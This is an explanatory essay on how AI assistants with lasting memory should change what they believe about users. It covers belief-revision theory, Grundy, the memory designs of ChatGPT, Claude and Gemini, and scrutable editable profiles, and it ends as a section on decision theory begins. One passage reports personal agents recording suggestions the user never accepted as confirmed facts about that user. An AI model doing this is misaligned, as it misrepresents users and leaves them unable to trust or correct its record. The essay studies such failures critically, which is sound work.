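# How much evidence an AI assistant with lasting memory should need before changing what it believes about its user

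## What an assistant remembers and what it means to change its mind

A persistent assistant is an AI assistant that carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones, as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude do. The user model is everything the assistant holds to be true of its user, however it is stored. Its entries are beliefs only in the sense that the assistant treats them as true when it answers a question or carries out a task. People change, misspeak, make exceptions and talk about other people, so a user model soon becomes inaccurate if it never changes or if it changes at every hint.

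Suppose an assistant's user model contains the entry "usually spends forty dollars on snacks", and the user, while planning a game night, says "make it sixty dollars". The old entry may always have been wrong, because the system misheard or took the figure from somebody else's shopping, in which case the assistant should delete it. Forty may have been right for a year until the user's usual spending rose, in which case the assistant should replace the entry but keep it as history. Or tonight may be an exception, and the entry should stay as it is. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, describe a recorded session with a voice assistant in which the user said that sixty was for tonight only and that forty should stay the usual limit. Without that remark, the assistant would have had to guess the new figure's scope, meaning whether it applied to this order, this project, or always.

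### From a message to a memory

Between the user's sentence and the assistant's later behaviour lie five steps, and a belief can change or go wrong at any of them.

The system must first detect that a message contains something worth remembering. *Jarvis* uses a decision model for this, which must assign a probability of at least 0.8 that the speaker is stating a lasting fact about themselves or asking the assistant to remember one. This is an evidence threshold, the probability a belief must reach before the assistant stores it or acts on it. Other filters work by topic. Anthropic says that Claude does not store sensitive information, such as health or religion, by default. On a plain reading, that default also excludes allergies, which a user might want the assistant to remember.

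Next the system writes the memory, which is when it makes many of its deliberate changes to beliefs. *Memory-R2* (2026), a research project that trains a small model to manage memories, prompts the model to break the conversation into single facts of at most twenty words, each in the third person and labeled with the identifier of the turn it came from. That identifier is a simple form of provenance, the record of where a belief came from. The model then compares each new fact with similar entries in the store and either inserts the fact, updates an old entry, deletes an old entry, or does nothing.

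The next step is consolidation, in which the system rewrites conversations, or notes about them, into fewer and shorter durable memories, losing some information each time. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the loss with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without any memory. They had the model write lessons from correct solutions to those same puzzles and revise its notes after each one. After ten rounds it solved 52.6% of them. When it wrote the notes in a single pass, it still solved 100%, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline. These notes were about tasks, not people, but one cause the researchers identified is also a concern for user models: rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson holds, such as "tonight". Consolidation can also hide a statement's source or date, or the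 fact that the user later corrected it, which *Voice Agents* (2026) calls provenance loss.

When a new conversation begins, the system retrieves the entries that seem relevant, usually those closest in meaning to the current message. If the search misses an accurate entry and finds an outdated one, only the outdated one can affect the reply. The model then uses the retrieved entries, though it can still set one aside in favour of what the user has just said, or ask. Some controls work only at this late stage. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" makes references to a piece of information rarer but leaves its source in place. Corrections can also arrive too late. *Voice Agents* points out that the hard part is getting a correction to decisions already under way that relied on the old information.

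Which step fails most often depends on the system. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down sales pitches without asking, and varied whether the user accepted it, ignored it, revised it or limited it. They then traced wrong actions back to the step at which the user's response was lost or disregarded. With the memory system LangMem, 46% of the errors arose when saving to memory. With A-Mem, 55% arose in retrieval. With MemOS, 47% arose when the model had the evidence but acted wrongly anyway. A model given the whole conversation history still made errors, 71% of them with the evidence in view. A rule about when to change a stored belief therefore governs only part of what the user experiences.

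Designers also differ on what the store should look like. In a list of saved notes, each entry stays the same until someone edits it, and entries can contradict each other. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's example of two notes that clashed in ChatGPT's older system: "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". The alternative is a profile that a background process rewrites from many conversations at once. ChatGPT's current memory works this way, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a planned trip to Singapore that the memory later records as a past one. A rewritten profile stays more current than a list, which goes out of date because nobody updates it. But the profile can change without the user having said anything about the belief in question, and afterwards it may be impossible to identify a single entry that changed.

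### What the beliefs are about and what they rest on

Three kinds of belief about the user matter here. Beliefs about identity cover the user's name, work, family, health and temperament. Beliefs about goals and preferences cover what the user wants, from a career change to a quiet restaurant. Hard limits are standing prohibitions or conditions, such as an allergy, a banned topic or "ask before deleting". These categories can overlap. "I'm vegetarian", which OpenAI gives as an example of a preference or constraint, could belong to any of the three. The category matters because getting a preference wrong produces a poor suggestion, while forgetting an allergy can put someone in hospital.

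Real user models contain a good deal of the first kind. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. They found personal data, as the law defines it, in 28% of the entries and psychological information in 52%. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. The shares are approximate because a language model labelled the entries, and its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of a hundred entries.

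A second division cuts across these kinds. A stated belief rests on something the user said about themselves. An inferred belief is one the system drew from behaviour, context or other beliefs and which the user never stated. It is easy to confuse this with the question of who asked for the memory. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a detected request from the user, and also that 84% were directly grounded in the user's conversation. Someone who mentions in passing that she is a nurse has stated it, even if she never asked the assistant to write it down. (The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", which would miss a request in other words.)

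The evidence for a belief also varies in strength. A direct statement from the user is the plainest kind, and a correction such as "no, that was my sister" also identifies the belief it overturns. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether models keep up with preferences that shift over long histories, shows how much a direct statement helps. On 109 items, the only sign that a preference had changed was an event in the user's life, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the new preference on 20.2% of them. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user stated the change, the figure rose to 46.8%, though the model still missed more than half of the changes it had been told about.

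Choices are harder to interpret than statements. A repeated choice can be good evidence, but a single choice rarely is. The prompt that *MemBubble* (2026) uses to check stored preferences accepts "likes romantic songs" for a user who keeps asking for them. *PreCoMem* (2026) gives the example of a user with a long record of loving parties who skips one. The system keeps its belief that the user is a "social enthusiast" and corrects it only after several later sessions have pointed towards solitude. Users seem to want this restraint. In interviews reported in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), people who use AI companions objected to broad personality labels drawn from a few disclosures, and described outdated memories, such as one about a cold from weeks before.

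Much of the text an assistant reads is not about the user, such as an email from a colleague, a document, or a remark to someone else in the room ("tell him I'll call back"). The *MemBubble* check therefore tests whether an opinion belongs to the user rather than to the assistant, a third party or a character in a story the user is writing. The system's own inference is the weakest evidence, because the system can later treat its guesses as support for further guesses. Chen and colleagues looked at suggestions that two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, made and the user never took up. Of the suggestions that reached memory, the agents recorded between 86% and 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user.

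### Wrong from the start, or out of date

Logicians and computer scientists were working on the forty-dollar problem long before chatbots had memories. Their field, belief-change theory, studies how a reasoner should absorb news that conflicts with what it already believes. In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) describe three basic operations: expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds one while removing whatever conflicts with it. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that a further operation, update, needed its own rules. They reserve "revision" for new information about a world that has stayed the same, and "update" for bringing beliefs into line with a world that has changed. An assistant therefore revises a belief about its user if the belief was wrong, and updates it if the belief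 was right until the user's life changed.

The same news can lead to different conclusions depending on which of the two applies. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, illustrate this with a basket that holds either an apple or a banana. If someone reports that it never held a banana, it must hold an apple. If someone reports having removed the banana, supposing there was one, the basket holds an apple or nothing. Put formally, let K be the set of situations the reasoner considers possible and N the set in which the news is true. When the two overlap, revision keeps the overlap, K ∩ N. Update takes each situation in K separately, moves it to whichever situations in N differ from it least, and pools the results. (When K and N do not overlap, revision has to give something up, and theorists rank beliefs by "entrenchment", roughly how reluctant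 the reasoner should be to part with each.)

Suppose a user model records that the user works at a hospital and, based on that, that she is comfortable with medical terms. She then writes, "I don't work at a hospital." If she never did, and had been asking questions for her sister, this is a revision, and the assistant should drop both the belief and the inference. If she left last month, it is an update. The assistant should change her current job but remember the old one, and she still knows the vocabulary. Treating her departure as a revision would discard accurate history and sound conclusions, while the opposite mistake would record a past job she never had and leave the assistant using terms she may not follow. If the assistant mistakes a one-time exception for either kind of change, it will keep applying the exception, for example by budgeting sixty dollars for snacks every week.

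Memory systems often blur the distinction between correcting an error and recording a change. *Memory-R2* respects it in part, since its model may delete an entry only if new information proves the entry false, "not merely outdated". But a prompt in *MemGuard* (2026) uses the same update operation to fix an error and to record a changed value, and the deletion operation in *MemFactory* (2026) covers both obsolete and contradicted facts. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reproduces the bluntest rule, which comes from the memory system LightMem. When two memories directly conflict, the model keeps the more recent one and deletes the older. If the model reads "sixty" and "forty" as a conflict, it deletes the usual budget. *Jarvis* guards against this by giving each personal fact a period of validity and a link to any record it replaces, and by letting only an explicit correction replace a saved fact.

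Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, show that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* argues that one cannot always tell revision from update. If a bird turns out not to fly, its wing may have just broken or may have been broken all along. Some news calls for both operations. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe someone who goes to bed believing the lawn is dry and wakes to find it wet. She revises her belief about the lawn, infers that it rained, and then updates her belief about the road. An assistant is often in the same position, because users mention a new job or a new baby without spelling out the consequences.

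Opinions differ on how much evidence an assistant should need before changing what it believes about its user. One position is that it should infer the most likely picture of the user from their words and behaviour, and update that picture without asking. Another is that it should keep only what the user has said or approved, leaving out unconfirmed guesses. A third is that the evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, so weak evidence may be enough to suggest a film but far too little to drop an allergy warning.

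## The case for inferring and revising automatically

People seldom tell an assistant about themselves directly. They ask for a recipe, complain about a landlord, or mention in passing that the baby is asleep. Supporters of automatic inference and revision believe such remarks are most of the evidence an assistant will ever get. Users had asked for hardly any of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied, so an assistant that waited for instructions would have stored very little about them. Those memories would also have gone out of date, since few people go back to tell a chatbot that a holiday is over. Keeping an old entry also means assuming that it is still true, as when an assistant lists a user as single because she said so three years ago.

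Asking users about themselves has drawbacks, which the computer scientist Elaine Rich described in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979). A system might need to ask so many questions that it would annoy people, and their answers might be wrong, because people do not always know the truth about themselves or want to tell it. Rich cited experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson suggesting that people are very bad at observing and reporting their own thinking. Other work, by McGuire and Padawer-Singer, suggested that people describe themselves by whatever sets them apart from the group they are in. Rich concluded that a system should not rely too heavily on direct answers and would have to infer a good deal from a few facts.

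### How Grundy guessed

Rich's program, Grundy, recommended novels, as a librarian would. It asked new users for their name and a few words describing themselves, and inferred almost everything else from stereotypes, which were sets of traits that tend to go together. Each trait in a stereotype had a value, often on a scale from −5 to 5, and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The "sports person" stereotype, for example, gave taste for thrills a value of 5, with a rating of 700, and taste for romance a value of −5, with a rating of 500. Certain events, which Rich called triggers, activated a stereotype. If a user said he did not watch television, Grundy applied its "non-TV person" stereotype, which suggested someone educated and serious, with a rating of 800. Rich set the rating below 1,000 because the user might just be unable to afford a television.

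Several stereotypes usually applied at once. When they gave different values for a numerical trait, Grundy averaged the values, weighting each by its rating, and gave the result a lower rating to reflect the conflict. One user called herself a feminist and an intellectual, and Grundy added "woman" based on her first name. The three stereotypes gave conflicting values for her piety, and the resulting belief had a rating of only 423. Two of them agreed that she was politically liberal, and that belief had a rating of 910. Grundy also stored the stereotypes behind each belief, an early form of provenance, so that it could revisit them if the belief proved wrong.

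Rich's sample dialogue shows such a repair. A user named John Greene described himself as humorous, eccentric and Jewish, among other things. From "Jewish" Grundy inferred that he was politically liberal and interested in religious questions, and it suggested a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. When he turned it down, Grundy asked him about its reasons for the suggestion, starting with those most likely to be wrong. The depth of the characters, the amount of romance and the politics were not the problem. His answer to the fourth question showed that he had no interest in the relationship of man to God, so Grundy changed its belief about his interest in religion and asked nothing more.

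Grundy also revised the stereotypes themselves. When new evidence about a user bore on a trait, it moved the stereotype's value v towards the value x suggested by the evidence, using (cv + x)/(c + 1). The constant c was large so that a few unusual users could not distort predictions about everyone else. Grundy adjusted its confidence in each value separately. A confidence rating r rose by s/r when new evidence with rating s agreed with the value, and fell by s/r when it conflicted. Evidence rated 800 would shift a rating of 200 by four points but a rating of 800 by only one, so the predictions with the highest confidence lost it most slowly. Some of them still improved. For example, Grundy toned down its initial assumption that men like very fast, suspenseful books after encountering a run of male intellectuals who also read philosophical novels.

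Rich tested the program on 23 people. They said they might like 102 of the 141 books that Grundy chose using its model of them (72%), against 54 of 114 books picked at random (47%). The gap probably overstates somewhat how much the inferences improved the choice of books. Grundy also used the model to decide which features of a book to mention, but described the random books by random features, so part of the gain may have come from better descriptions. People were also judging only whether a book sounded good.

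Rich directly checked Grundy's inferences about one interest. Grundy had marked ten users as interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them confirmed it. The tenth said he definitely was not interested, although he fitted three separate stereotypes that predicted he would be. Nine out of ten is a good score, but the group included so many intellectuals that guessing "interested" for everyone might also have done well.

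### What ChatGPT rewrites in the background

OpenAI adopted automatic revision in stages. In April 2024 it launched saved memories, which were notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI now compares the experience to talking with someone who jotted down a few things and forgot the rest. In April 2025 it added the first version of "dreaming", a background process that reads across past chats and decides what to remember without a request. That version supplemented the saved notes because it was not good enough to replace them. OpenAI's newer system can work without the notes. The company announced it on 4 June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes its output as a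 prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

The new system also takes the date into account, so it can change the planned trip to Singapore into a past one without hearing from the user. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for take-out that is still open tonight. Working from a stale memory, ChatGPT notes that it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and lists all-night restaurants there. With the rewritten memory, it suggests places near the user's home in California. In belief-change theory this is an update, and few users would think to request it. It is still an inference, though, and if the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, the profile now records a trip that did not happen.

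Another of OpenAI's examples shows the appeal of inferring preferences automatically. A user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a standard tourist itinerary. With memory, it plans the days around wildlife photography, treats strong air conditioning as essential in a hotel, and ranks the city's crowded food halls low because this user dislikes cramped seating when eating alone. Few users would think to list all these preferences in a request, and a form with a box for each would be impractical.

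OpenAI tested three abilities in its systems from different years, and The Decoder reports the scores. It tested recall with questions that ChatGPT could answer well only by using a fact about the user, such as which camera they own. The recall score rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. For preferences, OpenAI checked whether the reply respected what the user had said, for example whether a vegetarian got vegetarian meal suggestions. That score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. It tested staying current with questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed, and the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

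These are large gains, and they support the complaint that explicit notes miss things and go stale. But about one recall question in six, and one time-dependent question in four, still lacked a correct answer. The comparison is also with a list that OpenAI mostly left users to maintain, so it doesn't show how a well-kept list would have done.

More importantly, the tests do not measure whether an inferred belief is true. As OpenAI describes them, each test starts from something already known about the user and checks whether the reply uses it properly. A missing memory lowers the score, but a false one does so only if it spoils the answer. If ChatGPT remembers that a user is vegetarian and wrongly concludes that she is also religious, it would still suggest a vegetarian meal and pass the test. A system that infers more has more opportunities to make such errors, and the tests could not detect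 them.

### How Claude and Gemini differ

Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction from OpenAI. Claude used to summarise a user's chats into a single synthesis that it refreshed every 24 hours, and a small number of organisations still have that version. Claude now saves separate topics during the conversation, a change that iClarified's *Anthropic Unifies Claude Memory Across Chat and Cowork* (2026) dates to late August 2026. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, and the next conversation starts from the new date, though the user never said "remember this". Claude still forms and changes beliefs automatically, but it keeps them in short files that the user can open and edit one at a time.

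Claude's documented revisions are prompted by something that comes up in a chat or a task. ChatGPT rewrites its memory of a trip once the date has passed, but Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes nothing similar for Claude. In some organisations, though, the system deletes memories that have gone without an update for longer than the organisation's retention period. Users can also let Claude remember sensitive subjects, which it excludes by default, and they then see a notice whenever it saves something sensitive. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude then takes into account when it suggests recipes.

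Google's Gemini can draw on much more than conversation. In January 2026 Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, announced Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). He argues that the best assistants "don't just know the world; they know you". ChatGPT can also use connected email, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, but Google already holds years of such records for many of its users.

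Gemini does much of its inference only when the user asks a question. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of a user looking for restaurants near their hotel. The model searches the user's email for the trip, infers what they like from past restaurant bookings, and combines the results. A person's emails and photos often far exceed the million tokens (word fragments) the model can read at once, so a step called "context packing" selects the pieces that seem relevant. A belief formed this way need not be stored. Gemini may infer the user's taste in restaurants today and again next month from newer bookings, which keeps the belief current but leaves no stored entry to correct in between.

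This difference affects how a user gets the assistant to forget something. Claude stores a memory separately from the chat it came from, so deleting the chat doesn't delete the memory. Google tells Gemini users to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app that holds it, because Gemini could find it again in either place. Gemini also has stored beliefs. Users can enter facts for it to keep, and *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page, new in November 2026, that sorts what Gemini remembers into categories and includes a history of changes.

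Google has also published examples of how these inferences go wrong. Venkatachary warns that Gemini may take a receipt for heavy metal tickets as a sign of the user's taste when the tickets were a present for a brother. It may recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the next day, or an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. Woodward adds the case of someone who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course but does not love golf; according to MediaPost, the son does. In each case the record is genuine, but the conclusion drawn from it about the person is wrong. More data of the same sort would not help, because another hundred photos at the golf course would only make the wrong conclusion seem better supported.

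### What the view has to show

Automatic inference can succeed as a general policy only if the inferences are accurate. Researchers can test this directly by showing users the beliefs inferred about them and asking which are true, as Rich did for one belief with ten people. OpenAI's reported scores measure something else, and Google's list includes kinds of error but not how common they are.

Defenders can reply that inferences need not be right at once if errors correct themselves, and some errors do. A user who gets golf suggestions will probably object, and Woodward says that telling Gemini is enough to correct it. But this works only if the error produces something the user can see and reject. If an assistant wrongly concludes that a user is short of money, it may never mention the better hotel, and she won't know there is anything to correct. Rich noticed a milder form of the problem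 in Grundy, where early inferences had more influence than later ones because they steered the questions and observations that followed. Her program also needed four questions to find one bad inference about John Greene. Corrections can fail even when users volunteer them. Venkatachary describes a user who says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

Users must then catch any remaining errors. To do so, they need to see what the assistant believes, and ChatGPT's memory summary, for example, omits some of it. They also need to check what they see. Automatic inference is meant to spare users the work of answering questions and maintaining notes, but each belief they have to check adds back some of that work.

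## The case for keeping only what the user has said or approved

Under a stricter policy, the assistant relies on a belief about the user only after the user has confirmed it. If someone keeps asking about wildlife photography, the assistant may offer to remember that interest, but it adds the interest to the user model only if she agrees. Three independent arguments support this policy.

Whether a user considers herself religious, or wants to leave her job, is largely for her to say, and an assistant that decides the matter from her messages overrules her on a subject she knows better. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, treats this partly as a question of ownership, arguing in *Learner Control* (2001) that people should have access to personal information about themselves and control over it. This argument applies even to an assistant that guesses well, but it is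 weaker for beliefs on which the user has no special authority, such as how good her Spanish is.

Another argument is that people cannot dispute a belief they have never seen. Kay points out that people who can see a system's model of them can notice when it has inferred too much from too little. This argument gets weaker as inferences become more accurate, unlike the one about authority.

The last argument is that people can predict a system that follows an explicit rule. Kay describes "hunting", in which the user tries to work out how the system behaves while its behavior keeps changing as it updates its model of the user. If an assistant remembers only what the user has approved, she is more likely to know why this week's answers differ from last week's, because any change in the model began with her.

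### Beliefs stored with their evidence

Kay worked on teaching software, whose user models record what a student knows. She called a model scrutable if the user could see both its contents and the processes that produced them. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, gives the example of Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper and wonders why it has picked a story about a film starring Flipper the dolphin. Jane should be able to look up her supposed interest in such films and trace it to its sources. Perhaps she rated several highly, or ordered some from an online service that passes its records to the newspaper. If she ordered the films for a niece, she can then overrule the belief.

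Personis, a software framework for building scrutable models, stores evidence about the user and works out beliefs later. When an application learns something about the user, it sends the model a piece of evidence. The model adds the time, the application's name and the type of evidence, such as an explicit statement, and appends it to a list. When an application later requests a value, a filter selects the evidence that application is allowed to access, and a function called a resolver works out the value from it.

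The list for the snack budget might hold a statement from March that the usual limit is forty dollars and a sixty-dollar order from tonight. A resolver that takes the latest figure would return sixty, while one that ranks statements above purchases would return forty. Both items stay on the list either way, so the user can ask why the assistant believes the limit is forty dollars, or what it believed in May. If she corrects the assistant, her correction joins the list as evidence, and a resolver can rank it above everything else.

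Kay's policy is looser than her arguments might suggest, because her models may still contain inferences that the user has never approved. She requires only that the user can find an inference, see what it is based on and change it. Even that can be difficult. Kay imagines a student who opens her mathematics model and finds an entry for "minuend", which she can't judge because she doesn't know the word.

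### Negotiating with Mr Collins

A user who can overrule the model wins every disagreement, even when she is mistaken. In *Did I Say What I Think I Said, and Do You Agree with Me?* (1995), Bull and Pain tried discussion instead. For each type of sentence, their language-teaching program, Mr Collins, recorded its own estimate of the student's understanding and the student's confidence in her knowledge. Both the student and the program could challenge a belief, ask for an explanation, offer evidence, or suggest a compromise.

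Suppose a student is confident that she knows where pronouns go in a negative sentence, but the program's estimate is low.

1. She opens her model, which is a table with details in text, and sees the two measures. If she had not looked, the program could have raised the discrepancy itself.
2. She picks "system justify itself" from a menu, and the program cites sentences she got wrong.
3. She picks "justify myself" and gives a reason, for example that she has read about the rule since then.
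4. The program can accept her reason, challenge it, or suggest a level between the two.
5. If she accepts the compromise, the disagreement is over. If neither side gives way, the model keeps both beliefs, and neither overwrites the other.

Bull and Pain found that the nine students in their preliminary evaluation were willing to inspect their models and challenged entries they disagreed with. Most also liked the idea that the program could challenge them. Kerly, Ellis and Bull later built a chatbot, described in *CALMsystem*, that let learners negotiate over their models in ordinary language, which brings the idea close to a present-day assistant. Kerly and Bull describe how it stored the learner's self-rating and the system's rating separately, as numbers between 0 and 1, and showed each to ten- and eleven-year-olds as one of four levels. A child who put herself at 0.8 when the system put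 her at 0.4 would see "high" for her own rating and "moderate" for the system's.

The method transfers only partly to personal assistants. A tutor that doubts a student's claim can set another exercise, but no exercise will establish whether someone still wants to change careers. On such questions the assistant would have only its reading of the user's behaviour to weigh against her word, which the argument from authority favours. Keeping both the assistant's belief and the user's, clearly labelled, is still useful where the user may be wrong about herself.

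### Profiles in plain sentences

Most recommender systems represent a person as a long list of numbers that nobody can interpret. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the numbers with a few sentences, short and clear enough for the user to review and edit. One program would write this summary from ratings or past behaviour, and another would recommend items from the summary alone. That restriction is essential because a program that also used hidden data could ignore the user's edits.

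They illustrate the idea with an invented film viewer. From nine ratings, including a low one for *The Hangover*, the system concludes that the viewer likes science fiction and films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies. It recommends *The Waterboy* and *The Green Mile*, among others. The viewer then rewrites the summary to say that they dislike drunken behaviour and young people's antics but welcome refined romantic comedies. The new recommendations include *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival*. The ratings fitted both accounts of the viewer's taste, and only the viewer could tell the system which was right.

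Radlinski and colleagues also suggest a compromise with automatic inference, in which the profile would have one part for preferences the user has stated or confirmed and another for preferences the system has inferred but not yet checked. The system could then label each recommendation with the part it came from. The longer either part gets, the more it captures about a person, but the more effort it takes to check.

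### What an editable profile costs

Recommender research gives some idea of how much accuracy this approach might lose, because researchers can compare a system that reads only a written profile of the user with one that learns directly from people's ratings and choices. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that most studies have found the text-based systems about as accurate as existing ones and sometimes better, with a possible advantage for new users. For example, in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024), Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues had language models write profiles from people's reviews. On Amazon's film and television reviews, the better of their two versions scored 0.940 out of 1 for ranking quality, compared with 0.941 for the best conventional systems.

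That near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, obtained similar scores but noticed that the test only asked the system to order items the user had already chosen and reviewed. They set a harder task, which was to pick out one item the user had liked from among 99 the user had never reviewed. A conventional system trained to rank items placed the right one at the 81st percentile on average. Recommending the most popular items reached the 70th, and the text-profile system reached the 51st to 54th, where guessing would give the 50th.

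Mamie and van den Bergh also tested whether edits had any effect. They replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one whose favourite genre was crime and mystery thrillers. Crime titles rose by about four places in a list of 330, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while predicted ratings rose slightly in every genre. The model had mostly learned to use the profile to predict how generously the user rated films. The researchers attribute this to the training method, in which every example was a film the user had picked, so none paired a user with an unsuitable film. A user of such a system could read and correct her profile and still get much the same films.

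Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, found that editing a user's profile could change what a system recommended, but their method reduced ranking quality. They used AI models to describe clothes, film trailers and songs in words, wrote each user's profile from the descriptions, and connected the profiles to seven existing recommenders. Adding a film genre to the profile generally raised that genre's share of the top twenty recommendations, and removing one lowered it, although common genres such as drama were harder to shift. Compared with the original recommenders, ranking quality fell by 3% to 6% for films, 3% to 18% for clothes and 9% to 32% for music.

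Öncel and colleagues found that changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" in a profile consistently reduced horror recommendations only after they had trained the model on profiles that included dislikes. Ramos and colleagues report that the vast majority of their profiles contained only positive preferences. A user who adds a prohibition to a profile of that kind may find that it has no effect.

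All these accuracy scores come from profiles that no real user had corrected, so they leave out whatever people might gain by fixing mistakes. They also measure how well a system predicts past choices, so a user who adds that she would like to start watching documentaries could lower her profile's score while making it more useful to her.

Meta has deployed an editable profile on Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers interests from a user's activity, shows some of them in plain words and lets the user add or suppress entries. The system stores these edits separately from its inferences and gives the edits precedence until the user changes them. In a randomised test, the share of newly added interests that produced a matching video the same day was 33.5 percentage points lower when the parts of the system that act on additions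 were switched off.

Guo and colleagues also asked users directly whether inferred beliefs were correct, a check that OpenAI's reported scores don't include. The 393 users judged 7,261 displayed interests and rated about 88.5% of them accurate. That is a good result for automatic inference, but the system shows only a selection of what it infers, and an interest in painting is easier to infer correctly than a fear of failure. Of the rejected entries, 41% reflected content that people had viewed without personal interest, and 29% reflected passing interests.

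The evidence is mixed on whether people preferred what they had asked for. Users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of the others they saw. But they skipped the matching ones slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how much one trusts what people say over what they do.

### Keeping nothing unless asked

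Under the strictest form of this policy, the assistant begins every conversation knowing nothing about the user except what she has asked it to keep. She would know what it remembered because she had chosen it, and the assistant would not mistake spending sixty dollars one night for a habit. The most serious drawback is that the assistant would also forget a nut allergy she mentioned in passing, unless she thought to save it.

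The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued in his book *Delete* (2009), long before chatbots had memories, that digital systems should forget by default. He wrote that for most of history people forgot by default and remembered with effort, and that cheap storage has reversed this. He worried that a complete record ties people to who they used to be, and he proposed that they set an expiry date on information when they save it. His proposal is milder than starting with an empty memory, but it also requires a decision to keep something for longer.

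An assistant that forgets by default can still personalise its answers. Radlinski and colleagues suggest that people could keep a summary of their interests outside the assistant and choose when and how to share it. The assistant could then use the summary for one conversation and retain nothing. Personis has a similar principle, that the user controls what enters the model and what each application receives, so a restaurant service might receive the user's diet but not their medical history.

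### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that users will do the work. Kay concedes that control adds to the load on learners, may distract them from learning, and may not be something they want. She replies that people need it only occasionally and may go for long periods without using it, but it should be available when they choose to. This is enough for a scrutable model, which keeps using its inferences when people leave the controls alone, but it helps less with the stricter versions, in which an idle user has an almost empty profile. Radlinski and colleagues would reduce the effort by letting people select or edit ready-made phrases instead of writing their own. They acknowledge that users who could edit their profiles in early document-filtering systems failed to improve their results, but suspect that the keyword format was to blame.

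Users may also misdescribe themselves, by mistake or on purpose. Kay proposes that the system record which beliefs the user volunteered and which came from observing her, so that it can weigh them differently. She adds that refusing people direct control does not guarantee honest data. Some users of West, an early educational game with a computer coach, stopped playing properly and made moves just to see how the system would react. Negotiation may even improve people's accounts of themselves. In Kerly and Bull's study of 25 children, those who could discuss their models with the chatbot improved the accuracy of their self-assessments more than those who could only look at the models. However, the children were judging their knowledge of science, and it is uncertain whether discussion would also improve the accuracy of beliefs about what someone wants.

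The hardest objection is that an assistant can repeat an inference without storing it. If it can search old chats and email, as Gemini can, it may conclude each month that the user loves golf, even though her approved profile never mentions it. A rule about stored beliefs must therefore also limit which records the assistant may search. Even then, it could draw a false conclusion from the current conversation. Defenders can reply that such a conclusion lasts only as long as the conversation and rests on messages the user can see, though she may not know that the assistant has drawn it.

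Another reply is to store the user's rejections. Meta's system does this to stop later inferences from silently restoring interests the user has suppressed. Some still got through the existing filter, since Guo and colleagues found that a stronger one cut the same-day reappearance of suppressed interests by a further 11.8%. Storing a rejection also keeps a record of what the user wanted gone. If a user tells her assistant to stop assuming that she is pregnant, the instruction can last only if a note about pregnancy stays in her user model.

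## The case for asking more evidence where mistakes cost more

Automatic inference and prior approval each apply one rule to every belief, whether it is about a pregnancy or how long the user likes replies to be. The third view requires more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. It draws on decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and unlike the other two, it can give a number for how much evidence each belief needs.

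### Where the threshold comes from

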